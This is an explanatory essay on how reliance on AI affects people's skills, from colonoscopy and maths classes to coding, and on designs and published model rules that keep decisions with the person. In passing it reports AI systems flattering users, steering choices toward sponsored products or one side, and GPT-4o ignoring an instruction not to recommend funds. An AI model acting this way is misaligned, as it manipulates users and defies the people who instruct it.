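During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. AI tools can mark suspected growths on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors with an average of 27.6 years' experience at four Polish centres. After the centres introduced AI in late 2021, they used it on some days and not on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

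| | Before AI arrived | Afterwards, AI off | Afterwards, AI on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopies | 795 | 648 | 734 |
| Doctor found at least one adenoma | 28.4% | 22.4% | 25.3% |

The fall of 6 percentage points in unaided detection (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. Even when they used AI, the doctors found adenomas less often than they had before it was introduced, though that difference could be due to chance.

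Nobody randomly assigned doctors to use AI, so something else may have caused the fall. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, and busier doctors may have looked less carefully. Detection also fell most at the two centres that had started with the highest rates, as one would expect if those rates had been high partly by luck. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per patient did not change.

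Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over decades. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests in Science Media Centre España's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that the doctors may have changed their habits. If so, they still had the skill but were not using it.

Later studies have not confirmed the decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of colonoscopies before AI and 27.2% after its removal. For the seven less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3% afterwards. Neither group's change from before to after was statistically significant.

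However, the Norwegian trial can't rule out a loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, its confidence interval runs from a fall of about 5 points to a rise of about 2, so it includes a decline nearly as large as the Polish one. AI had not improved these doctors' results while they had it, so they may never have relied on it. The less experienced doctors were still learning, so improvement from ordinary practice could have hidden some loss.

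Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish decline may be temporary, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days while the Norwegians had stopped. A three-year Japanese study makes that explanation less convincing. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) followed a centre with AI in half of its examination rooms. Its doctors also worked with and without AI, but their unaided detection did not decline, and those who had been good at finding adenomas improved. *Reply to Henry and East* suggests that these doctors may have learned from the AI, though three years of practice could also explain the improvement.

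*Augmentation or erosion?* reports a search that found no direct evidence of lost clinical skill besides the Polish study. Experienced doctors may lose skill by using AI, but one study is not enough for a hospital to assume a loss of 6 points.

### Students and programmers learning something new

The evidence is stronger for people who are still learning. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with nearly 1,000 high school students in Turkey. In each of four sessions, a teacher explained a mathematics topic, the students practised, and then they took an exam without any help. During practice, some students used only their books and notes, some also had an ordinary chatbot running on GPT-4, and others had a tutor version of it.

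Compared with students who had no AI, those with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher during practice but 17% lower on the exam. Those with the tutor version scored 127% higher during practice and about the same on the exam. *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning by acting as a crutch* (Dolan, 2026) found that most users of the ordinary chatbot simply asked for the answer. They also thought they had learned as much as the other students, so they had no reason to change how they used it.

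The tutor version gave hints instead of answers, and teachers had supplied it with correct solutions, while the ordinary chatbot was right only 51% of the time. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the hints from the effect of the accuracy. It also measured learning over only a single session. *Cognitive Task Substitution, Cognitive Offloading, and Behavioral Dependency on Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Technologies* (Agrawal, Sutar and Singh, 2026) describes a smaller but longer trial by Barcaui. On a test after 45 days, students who had studied with ChatGPT got 57.5% right, compared with 68.5% for those who had studied without it.

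Adults learning on the job face a similar problem. In a 2026 trial by Anthropic, 52 mostly junior software developers wrote two features with Trio, a code library that none of them knew. A randomly chosen group had an AI assistant that could write the code, and everyone took the same quiz afterwards. The group with the assistant averaged 50% on the quiz, while those who coded by hand averaged 67%. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The largest gap in scores was on finding and explaining errors in code, the skill a developer most needs to check a model's work.

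Anthropic watched recordings of the AI group and sorted people by how they had used the assistant.

| How they used the assistant | People | Quiz score | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 86% | 24 |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 |
| Had it do everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
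| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Had it find and fix their errors | 4 | 24% | 31 |

The 12 people in the first three rows averaged 69%, about the same as those who coded by hand. The two people with the highest scores had let the assistant write the code, so writing every line by hand may not be essential to learning. But these groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so someone curious enough to ask how the code works might have learned more with any method.

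People can also learn from a model's help. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* reports an experiment with 274 people, in which those who received mathematics help written by ChatGPT had learning gains of 17%, compared with 1.85% for those who received no help. The Turkish students without AI, by contrast, had their notes and a textbook.

### Keeping a skill but not using it

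Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, tested adults on a skill that most already had. In one experiment, 585 people solved a few easy fraction problems and then 11 harder ones, either alone or with GPT-5 available. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and set three more problems. People could skip any problem, and there was no penalty for a wrong answer, so skipping was mainly a sign that they did not want to try.

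| | Solved without AI | Skipped |
|---|---|---|
| Never had AI | 77% | 7% |
| Had AI, all users | 71% | 10% |
| Had AI and mostly asked for answers | 65% | 13% |
| Had AI and mostly asked for hints | 76% | 5% |
| Had AI but reported not using it | 89% | 7% |

The AI had the correct solution to every problem, so a model can harm later performance without making mistakes. People are unlikely to forget how to subtract fractions in 15 minutes, which suggests that at least some of those who had asked for answers were making less effort. However, the people without AI had also practised on 11 problems, which probably made them better at the last three.

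The evidence on effort itself is mixed. The overall difference in skipping could easily be due to chance. It was clearer among people who had mostly asked the AI for answers, but they had chosen to use it that way, so they may already have been more inclined to skip. Participants also earned nothing extra for right answers. In the film experiments, a stake of only 10 cents made people more careful, so a professional whose job depends on the result might make the effort without the AI.

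### Deadlines and having to defend a decision

Researchers know much less about how reliance affects the skill of making judgement calls than about how it affects skill at fractions or coding. Judgement calls lack the right answers that fractions and code have, so no score would show that the skill had declined. *AI shortcuts may weaken managers' judgment, researchers warn* (Nordqvist, 2026) summarises a theoretical model, published in the *Academy of Management Review* in August 2026, that proposes two opposite effects on managers.

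The model concerns practical wisdom, such as knowing what deserves attention in a dispute with a supplier. Managers develop it by gathering information first-hand, hearing colleagues disagree and living with uncertainty. A manager with a deadline has good reason to accept the AI's first interpretation, but each time they do, they miss some of the experience that builds judgement. A manager who must justify the decision to colleagues, customers or a regulator has reason to question the AI's answer and compare it with other evidence, which may strengthen their judgement.

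Nobody has tested this model on managers, but it is plausible. If it is right, a company's deadlines and review meetings may affect its managers' skill as much as its choice of software. But many managers have both a deadline and a decision to defend, and a language model can write the defence too. Most analysts in the farming trial justified their choices with arguments the agent had supplied. Having to defend a decision is therefore more likely to build judgement if someone questions the manager in person, for example by asking what would have made the rejected option better.

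### Why Go players improved

The best evidence that people can become more skilled after machines overtake them comes from the board game Go. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, in 2016. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023), Shin, Kim and colleagues examined more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. They used a Go program to estimate how each move affected the player's chance of winning, compared with the move the program would have made. Players made significantly better decisions after superhuman programs appeared. They also played more moves that had never been recorded before, and the quality of these new moves improved.

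Because a program rated the moves, players who had memorised sequences it rated highly would score well even without understanding them. The rise in good new moves suggests that players learned more than these sequences.

Go players may have improved because they study with AI programs but play matches without them. The programs also assess every move, and this kind of feedback seems to help people work with AI. A doctor who has AI on during every examination gets neither practice without it nor separate feedback on what they would have found alone. The Go evidence therefore supports using AI for training, but it doesn't show that people keep a skill when AI does the work.

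### When losing a skill does no harm

Many people can no longer do long division, and few of them mind. If a machine is always available and does the job better, losing the skill may do no harm. In a comment republished by Science Media Centre España, Allan Tucker, a professor of AI, describes one side of the argument over the Polish study as "who cares if more cancer is identified".

Whether a loss matters depends partly on how often the machine is available. Suppose doctors find adenomas in 28% of patients before they have AI. Once they are used to it, they find them in 32% with AI and 22% without. If AI is available for a share u of patients, the new arrangement finds more adenomas when

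32u + 22(1 − u) > 28

This holds when u is above 60%. A clinic with AI in every room would gain despite its doctors' loss of skill, but one with AI in half its rooms would lose. On the Polish figures, even a clinic with AI in every room would lose, because detection with AI (25.3%) was below the doctors' original unaided rate (28.4%).

Larger studies are more favourable to AI. The American Gastroenterological Association's *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* covers more than 334,000 colonoscopies in a US health network for veterans. Adenoma detection rose by 4 percentage points at facilities that adopted AI and fell slightly at the others. The purpose of finding adenomas is to prevent cancer, but *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* reports that no randomised trial has yet shown that AI in colonoscopy reduces cancer cases or deaths.

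An average can also hide the cases where skill matters most, because a machine may fail just when the situation is unusual and dangerous, or for every user at once. In an earlier version of their paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, Bastani and colleagues cite US aviation regulators, who recommended that pilots minimise their use of autopilot so they could still fly safely when it failed.

Losing a skill is harmless when the machine does better than a skilled person on the cases that come up, is available nearly all the time, and does not depend on its users to catch its mistakes. Calculators meet these conditions, but an AI that reads scans under a doctor's supervision does not, however accurate it is, because the doctor is there to catch its errors. A hospital that treats its doctors' loss of skill as harmless can't also count on them as a safeguard. It has accepted that the AI will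 replace their judgement, and it still needs a few experts who can tell whether the AI is getting worse. Training those experts is difficult if trainees never do the work themselves.

An organisation that wants its staff to keep the skill has to provide practice. Xu and colleagues propose protected exercises in which doctors reason without AI. If a clinic with the detection rates above switched AI off for one patient in ten, its doctors would find fewer adenomas in those patients. Practising on recorded cases with known results would avoid this, but nobody has shown how much practice is enough.

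No score can establish that a model makes better judgement calls than a person, so that claim can't justify relying on one. Someone who always lets a model choose between defensible options may lose the habit of considering the case for the option it rejected. They would then have trouble noticing that the model's choices no longer matched what they wanted.

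## Interfaces and model behaviour that leave the decision with the person

Software can prompt people to consider the option they are about to reject. An assistant might wait for the user's own view before giving advice, or make the case against its own recommendation. These designs are meant to augment people's judgement by ensuring that whoever approves a decision has also weighed it. Most of them take extra time, and people often like them less than an assistant that just answers. Developers can also train a model to respect users' decisions wherever people use it, and OpenAI and Anthropic have published rules for this.

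### Asking for the person's view first

In the simplest design, the assistant asks what the person thinks before it offers an opinion. Someone deciding whether to move to another city might write that they lean towards staying because of their parent. With this record, they can tell whether the model's advice changed their view and ask which fact or argument changed it.

In the farming trial, the agent usually stated its view before the analyst had formed one, so this design would have changed most of those conversations. But it offers only partial protection, because analysts who had already taken a side often switched when the agent disagreed.

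Asking people for their own answer first can also make them too attached to it, as may have happened to the radiologists who read knee scans. This does the most harm on questions that the model answers more accurately than the person. A judgement call has no right answer, so asking first suits the choice between two cities better than a comparison of their tax rates.

The model should also answer without being given the person's view, since GPT-4 tended to repeat the doctors' diagnoses in the Stanford trial. An ordinary chatbot takes the whole conversation as input, so a designer would have to send the question alone to a separate copy of the model.

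### Commenting on the person's own reasoning

An assistant can also comment only on the person's plan, without recommending one of its own. Reicherts, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself*, compared this approach with giving recommendations. They asked 21 people, most of them experienced investors, to build a portfolio for an imaginary cautious 40-year-old from 31 exchange-traded funds, which hold many shares but trade like a single share. Participants first built the portfolio without AI, then revised it twice, once with each of two GPT-4o assistants, in random order.

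When people pressed a button, one assistant, RecommendAI, suggested funds to buy or sell. The other, ExtendAI, asked people to write down what they planned to do and why. It returned their text with comments in bold, for example on risks they had missed or purchases that overlapped. It was instructed not to recommend particular funds.

| | RecommendAI | ExtendAI |
|---|---|---|
| Average time on the task | 8.6 minutes | 17.5 minutes |
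| Funds examined, out of 31 | 12.9 | 19.7 |
| Countries added to the portfolio | 2.3 | 3.0 |
| Confident in the decision | 86% | 67% |
| Satisfied after seeing the result | 43% | 67% |
| Would use such an assistant | 86% | 76% |
| Preferred it overall | 11 people | 10 people |

People took twice as long with ExtendAI and spent about half of that time writing. They examined more funds and spread their money over slightly more countries, which usually lowers risk. However, portfolios made with RecommendAI were slightly better balanced across industries. Individual results varied by far more than these average differences, and Reicherts and colleagues did not test whether the differences could be due to chance.

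With RecommendAI, far more people were confident beforehand than were satisfied afterwards, while with ExtendAI the two proportions were equal. People may have understood the risks better when they had made the plan themselves. But the prices were invented, so some of the disappointment may only reflect how the recommended funds happened to perform.

The study also measured each assistant's influence. RecommendAI had suggested 45% of the trades people made with it. With ExtendAI, 23% of the trades were not in the person's written plan. These figures are not comparable, because people might have made some of the suggested trades anyway. ExtendAI's figure is more informative, since the written plan records what each person intended beforehand.

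Some participants disliked RecommendAI because it left them out of the decision, and one said they had followed it "without thinking too much about it". Others found ExtendAI's comments too general to act on, or resented having to type out their reasons. 52% thought ExtendAI gave them new insights, compared with 67% for RecommendAI. Reicherts and colleagues suggest that ExtendAI's comments helped so subtly that people often didn't notice. If so, a company that chose between the two based on user ratings could drop the design that led to better decisions.

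ExtendAI seemed most useful to people who were still making up their minds. Those who already had a detailed plan tended to dismiss ExtendAI's criticism, and one admitted to looking for sentences that confirmed their strategy. Another worried that such confirmation would make them overconfident. An assistant like this should therefore ask for a rough plan before the person becomes attached to one.

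### Asking questions without giving answers

The Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), which studies how people make decisions, tested a chatbot that asks questions and gives no answers. BIT's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) reports on 3,793 adults in the UK and US, randomly assigned to four groups. The first group had no AI, and the second could consult a chatbot if they wished. The third had to send the chatbot at least one message before answering each question. The fourth had to do the same, but their chatbot was instructed to help them reflect and not to give answers.

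The questions tested well-known biases. In one, people had booked a hotel room for a club meeting and then learned that the local library was offering a better room for free. They couldn't get their money back, so the amount they had paid should not have affected their choice, but people were 29 percentage points more likely to keep the hotel room if they had paid $300 than if they had paid $30. In another, taxi drivers had an unlucky trip on the more reliable of two routes and had to choose a route for the next one.

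| What influenced people | Effect without AI | Effect with required use of the answering chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Money already spent on the hotel | 29 points | 16 points |
| One unlucky taxi trip | 32 points | 10 points |
| A random number shown before guessing US births per day | 24,000 births | 2,000 births |

Giving answers therefore worked well on these questions. For the number of births (about 9,900 a day), the chatbot could supply the right figure. Some of the hotel effect may not have been a mistake, because people who had paid only $30 still owed $270, which gave them an extra reason to cancel.

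The answering chatbot made a fourth bias worse. People chose between a cheap online magazine subscription and an expensive bundle of the online and print editions. Some also saw a decoy, the print edition alone at the same price as the bundle, which is supposed to make the bundle look like a bargain. BIT found that the chatbot could recognise the decoy, explain it and still recommend the bundle.

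The reflective chatbot did not significantly reduce the hotel effect, and it reduced the taxi effect less than the answering chatbot did. It made the clearest difference on a moral question. People judged whether Denise may switch a train onto a side track, killing one person to save five, and whether Frank may push a man in front of a train to save five. Among people who saw Denise's case first, those with the reflective chatbot gave more similar answers in the two cases. BIT suggests that the chatbot's questions led them to notice what the cases had in common.

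A model's questions can steer people even when the model states no view. A question about what moral dilemmas have in common encourages people to treat them alike, and a question about how they differ would probably do the opposite. Treating them alike is not necessarily better, since many people think that using someone's body to stop a train is wrong in a way that switching tracks is not.

Many participants also gave up. Of those who started, 94% finished in the group without AI, 83% in the group with the optional chatbot, 70% in the group that had to consult the answering chatbot and 65% in the group that had to consult the reflective one. Most of the loss came from making people use a chatbot at all, with waits of up to ten seconds for a reply. The reflective chatbot's questions account for only about five percentage points. Someone with a real decision to make may be more patient than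 a survey participant, but can also switch to a chatbot that answers at once.

The dropouts make the comparisons less reliable, because the people who stayed were not a random selection. In the reflective group, 50% had used a language model before, compared with 42% in the group without AI. BIT also gave everyone two more problems to solve without AI and found no significant differences between the groups. A single session of questions, about ten minutes long, apparently did not teach people to avoid the biases on their own.

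### Arguing both sides

For judgement calls, Herdagdelen and colleagues propose that agents argue for both options. In the farming task, an agent would make the best case for yield per hectare and the best case for yield per unit of cost. The analyst would then have to decide which measure suited the cooperative.

A related idea is "evaluative AI", which Miller proposed in 2023. The person suggests possible answers, and the software gives evidence for and against each one without recommending any. A doctor might ask for the evidence for and against pneumonia, then heart failure. The person therefore chooses which options to consider. If the model draws up the list, it still determines what the person considers, even when it gives evidence on both sides of each option.

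Reicherts and colleagues describe two tests of such designs. In one, Ma and colleagues compared ordinary recommendations with a balanced analysis of every possible answer and with criticism of the user's preferred answer. Each had advantages and disadvantages, and recommendations were not always the most effective. But the task was to classify short texts, which is far simpler than deciding where to live. In the other test, pilots received continuous information to help them choose an airport. They accepted this more readily than direct recommendations and relied less on bad advice. They decided faster when they received both information and recommendations.

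An agent that argues both sides can still favour one, for instance by raising more doubts about the other, as the shopping assistant did to promote sponsored books. Researchers could check for this by repeating the farming trial with agents that argue for both options, flipping a coin to decide which case comes first. If about half of the analysts' choices were for the option presented first, the order would not be influencing them.

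Presenting two sides is also misleading when the evidence strongly favours one. A patient who reads three arguments for a proven treatment and three against it may think doctors are divided. The design therefore suits questions with more than one defensible answer, which the model has to identify.

### Forced pauses

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested ways of making people think before they accept a recommendation. In an experiment with 199 people, some had to wait for the AI's recommendation, some had to answer before seeing it, and some saw it only if they asked. People relied on wrong advice less often with these designs than when they received a recommendation and an explanation straight away.

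Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. The designs also helped people who enjoy thinking hard more than people who don't, so a forced pause may be least helpful to those most inclined to accept whatever the model suggests.

Less overreliance doesn't guarantee better decisions, because a person who stops to think may also reject a right answer. With a model that is right 90% of the time, the reviewer in the earlier example was 89.5% accurate. If a pause raised the share of the model's errors they correct from 40% to 50%, but also raised the share of right answers they change to wrong ones from 5% to 7%, their accuracy would fall to 88.7% (0.9 × 0.93 + 0.1 × 0.5).

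Pauses also take time. If someone receives 100 suggestions a day, a 30-second pause before each one adds up to 50 minutes, while pausing before only the ten riskiest takes five. *From Consumption to Reflection* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar system, which adds short reflection steps when reasoning seems likely to go wrong and records the assumptions behind the decision. The paper reports no experimental results, and the system needs a reliable way to detect risk, which a model's stated confidence does not provide. A simpler rule would be to pause before anything the person cannot undo, such as sending a letter of resignation.

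### One request answered in three ways

Suppose someone loses their job two weeks before a $30,000 bonus is due and asks a model whether to sue. Their lawyer puts the chance of winning at 50% and would charge $12,000 whether they win or lose.

| Style | Reply |
|---|---|
| Verdict | "Yes, sue. On your lawyer's estimate, you would come out $3,000 ahead on average." |
| Argued comparison | "Suing could gain you $18,000 after costs and make your employer answer for what it did. But you are just as likely to lose $12,000, and the case may take a year. It makes sense if you can afford to lose and care about holding them to account. Otherwise, try to settle." |
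| Questions first | "What do you most want from this: the money, an apology or to move on? Could you afford to lose $12,000? Do you need a reference from this employer?" |

The arithmetic is correct (0.5 × 30,000 − 12,000 = 3,000), but the verdict assumes that the person wants only to maximise their average gain. If they would pay $5,000 to avoid a year of litigation, suing leaves them $2,000 worse off on average by their own standards. The model cannot work out that $5,000 from the lawyer's estimate, and the person may not have thought about it until asked.

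The comparison shows the assumption and what would change the advice. It is probably the most useful reply for someone who already knows what they want. Someone who is angry and hasn't thought about the coming year may gain more from the questions, but only if they answer honestly and don't look for a model that will recommend suing.

All three replies leave out the deadline for bringing an employment claim. Many countries allow only a few months, so a person who spends weeks reflecting may lose the right to sue. The person needs to know the deadline whatever their goals are, so a model should mention it at once in any style of reply. It could then ask what matters most to the person and base its recommendation on the answer.

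### How OpenAI relates agency to intent

OpenAI's published Model Spec describes how the company's models should behave. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised it around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI calls faithfulness the foundation and describes it as understanding people and helping them pursue what matters to them. Supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

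OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* argues that models need to understand people's intentions and values so they can use good judgement when instructions don't cover a situation. But a model that tries to work out what someone really wants may overrule what they asked for. OpenAI warns, in a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), that a model that privately decides what a person wants substitutes its own judgement for theirs.

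OpenAI's approach is to let the model raise what it expects the person to care about, but not act as though they had already agreed. In its example, a user might later regret sending an angry email. The model can point this out and help the user reflect, but it should not treat "its prediction of what the user might eventually decide" as a decision. Mowshowitz summarizes this as warning people that they are making a mistake but letting them make it.

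Respecting a user's agency therefore limits how a model may pursue faithfulness. A personal agent might correctly predict that its user would accept a job offer after a week's thought. It could say so and explain why, but it could not accept the offer for the user. This lets users make up their own minds, which matters most when they discover their goals only by considering the options.

OpenAI also tells its models to approach questions objectively by default. A user or developer can ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not adopt one just because the person seems to want to hear it. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) explains that such defaults should change only on explicit instruction, so that the change is visible.

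However, the change is visible only to whoever gives the instruction. If a shop builds an assistant on OpenAI's model and asks it to take the shop's side, the shop's customers may never see that instruction. OpenAI says it intends to optimise replies for users' benefit and not for revenue. It has also promised not to use hidden instructions to compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT, but that promise does not cover products that other companies build.

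Mowshowitz thinks the new Spec is much like the old one and objects that many of its new examples have obvious answers. The angry email is arguably one of these, since few people would mind a quick warning. The example gives little guidance on what to do when a user has ignored three warnings, or when a user's plan seems unwise to the model but reflects values it doesn't share.

### Autonomy, dependence and manipulation in Claude's constitution

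*Claude's constitution* sets out the character and behaviour Anthropic wants from Claude. Anthropic generally prefers good values and judgement to strict rules, because rules can fail in situations nobody foresaw, but it accepts that judgement is less predictable and harder to evaluate.

Anthropic wants Claude to respect people's right to make decisions that are theirs to make. If someone plans something legal that endangers only themselves, Claude may voice concern but should generally put the person's freedom to choose first.

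Depending on Claude is acceptable if the person would approve of it after thinking about it. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn programming, in which case Claude can simply write it. If they have said they want to improve their skills, Claude should help them learn. This distinction is sensible, but people sometimes misjudge how relying on a model affects them. The Turkish students who used the ordinary chatbot did not notice that they were learning less, so they would probably have approved of relying on it.

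Claude should influence people only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound arguments, and never by exploiting psychological weaknesses. Influence that Claude would not be comfortable disclosing is a warning sign of manipulation. This test would catch a hidden sales instruction, but not the one-sided advice in the farming trial. An agent could disclose that it had used accurate facts to argue for yield per hectare, and most analysts would still have heard the case for only one measure.

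### Candour, neutrality and too many questions

A model that gives its opinion can settle a choice that belongs to the person. Telling the dismissed employee that they should not sue, for example, may be enough to stop them. But hiding the opinion is a poor solution, because people who ask for advice usually want to hear it, and it can still affect which facts the model mentions.

The model can reduce this influence by saying what its opinion depends on. If it says "I would settle, because I think avoiding a year of litigation is worth more than $3,000" instead of only "I would settle", the person can see exactly where they might disagree. The stated reason also separates the arithmetic, which the model can do well, from the value of avoiding litigation, which only the person can decide. Some people will adopt the model's value anyway, but they at least know that they are choosing one.

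A model can also be too neutral. Suppose the lawyer had put the chance of winning at 10%. The employee would then lose $9,000 on average by suing (0.1 × 30,000 − 12,000), but a model that listed three reasons on each side would make it look like an even bet. The model should state plainly that suing makes no financial sense. The employee may still want to sue on principle, but they should know how much they can expect to lose.

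Asking a person questions respects their right to choose, but it can also imply that they haven't thought about the decision. Someone who has discussed a lawsuit with their family for months and asks only for help with a letter doesn't need another conversation about their goals. OpenAI's March account gives the example of a user who wants a business plan for a tobacco company. The model may write the plan, but raising ethical questions first would break the rules.

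Asking too often also wastes time. Three one-minute questions before each of 20 small daily decisions would take an hour a day. A model could save its questions for choices that are hard to reverse and depend on what the person wants, and ask each question only once. If the person declines to answer, the model should still give the help they asked for.

People could also choose whether a model gives them answers, comparisons or questions. This fits the even split between RecommendAI and ExtendAI, and it respects users as adults. But people often prefer the design that requires less effort, so many would choose answers even where questions would help them more. People should be free to make that choice for decisions about their own lives, but a hospital has good reason to set the design for its doctors.

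### Evidence that models follow these rules

Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. Anthropic acknowledges in *Claude's new constitution* that Claude's outputs might not always live up to the constitution's ideals.

In March, OpenAI explained why models don't always follow the Spec. Training can lag behind changes to the Spec, or accidentally teach behaviour that conflicts with it. Training also can't cover every situation, and a model that gives the right replies in training for the wrong reasons may behave differently elsewhere. Training on users' ratings can reward flattery, so it is a likely way for models to accidentally learn behaviour that undermines users' agency.

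OpenAI has also released tests that check its models against as many of the Spec's rules as possible, with a few scenarios for each rule. OpenAI concludes that newer models comply better, though a small part of the improvement comes from judging older models by rules written later. This is useful evidence, but OpenAI wrote both the rules and the tests, and it published the results seven months before the October Spec.

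Other researchers have found less reassuring evidence, including the flattery that Cheng and colleagues measured and the romantic messages that Claude wrote for users to send. When Reicherts and colleagues were developing ExtendAI, GPT-4o occasionally recommended specific funds despite a direct instruction not to. Most of these results concern models from before the latest rules, so current models may do better. But the results show that writing a rule down, or even putting it in the model's instructions, does not ensure that the model follows it.

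These tests also examine only what the model writes. A reply can satisfy every rule on objectivity and still determine the person's choice, for instance because most readers favour whichever option comes first. To measure such effects, a developer would have to vary the replies at random and record what people choose. If 60% of users chose to settle when the case for settling came first and 45% did when it came second, the order alone would have changed at least 15 of every 100 decisions. A developer could run this test on minor choices without much risk to users and publish the result alongside its rules.
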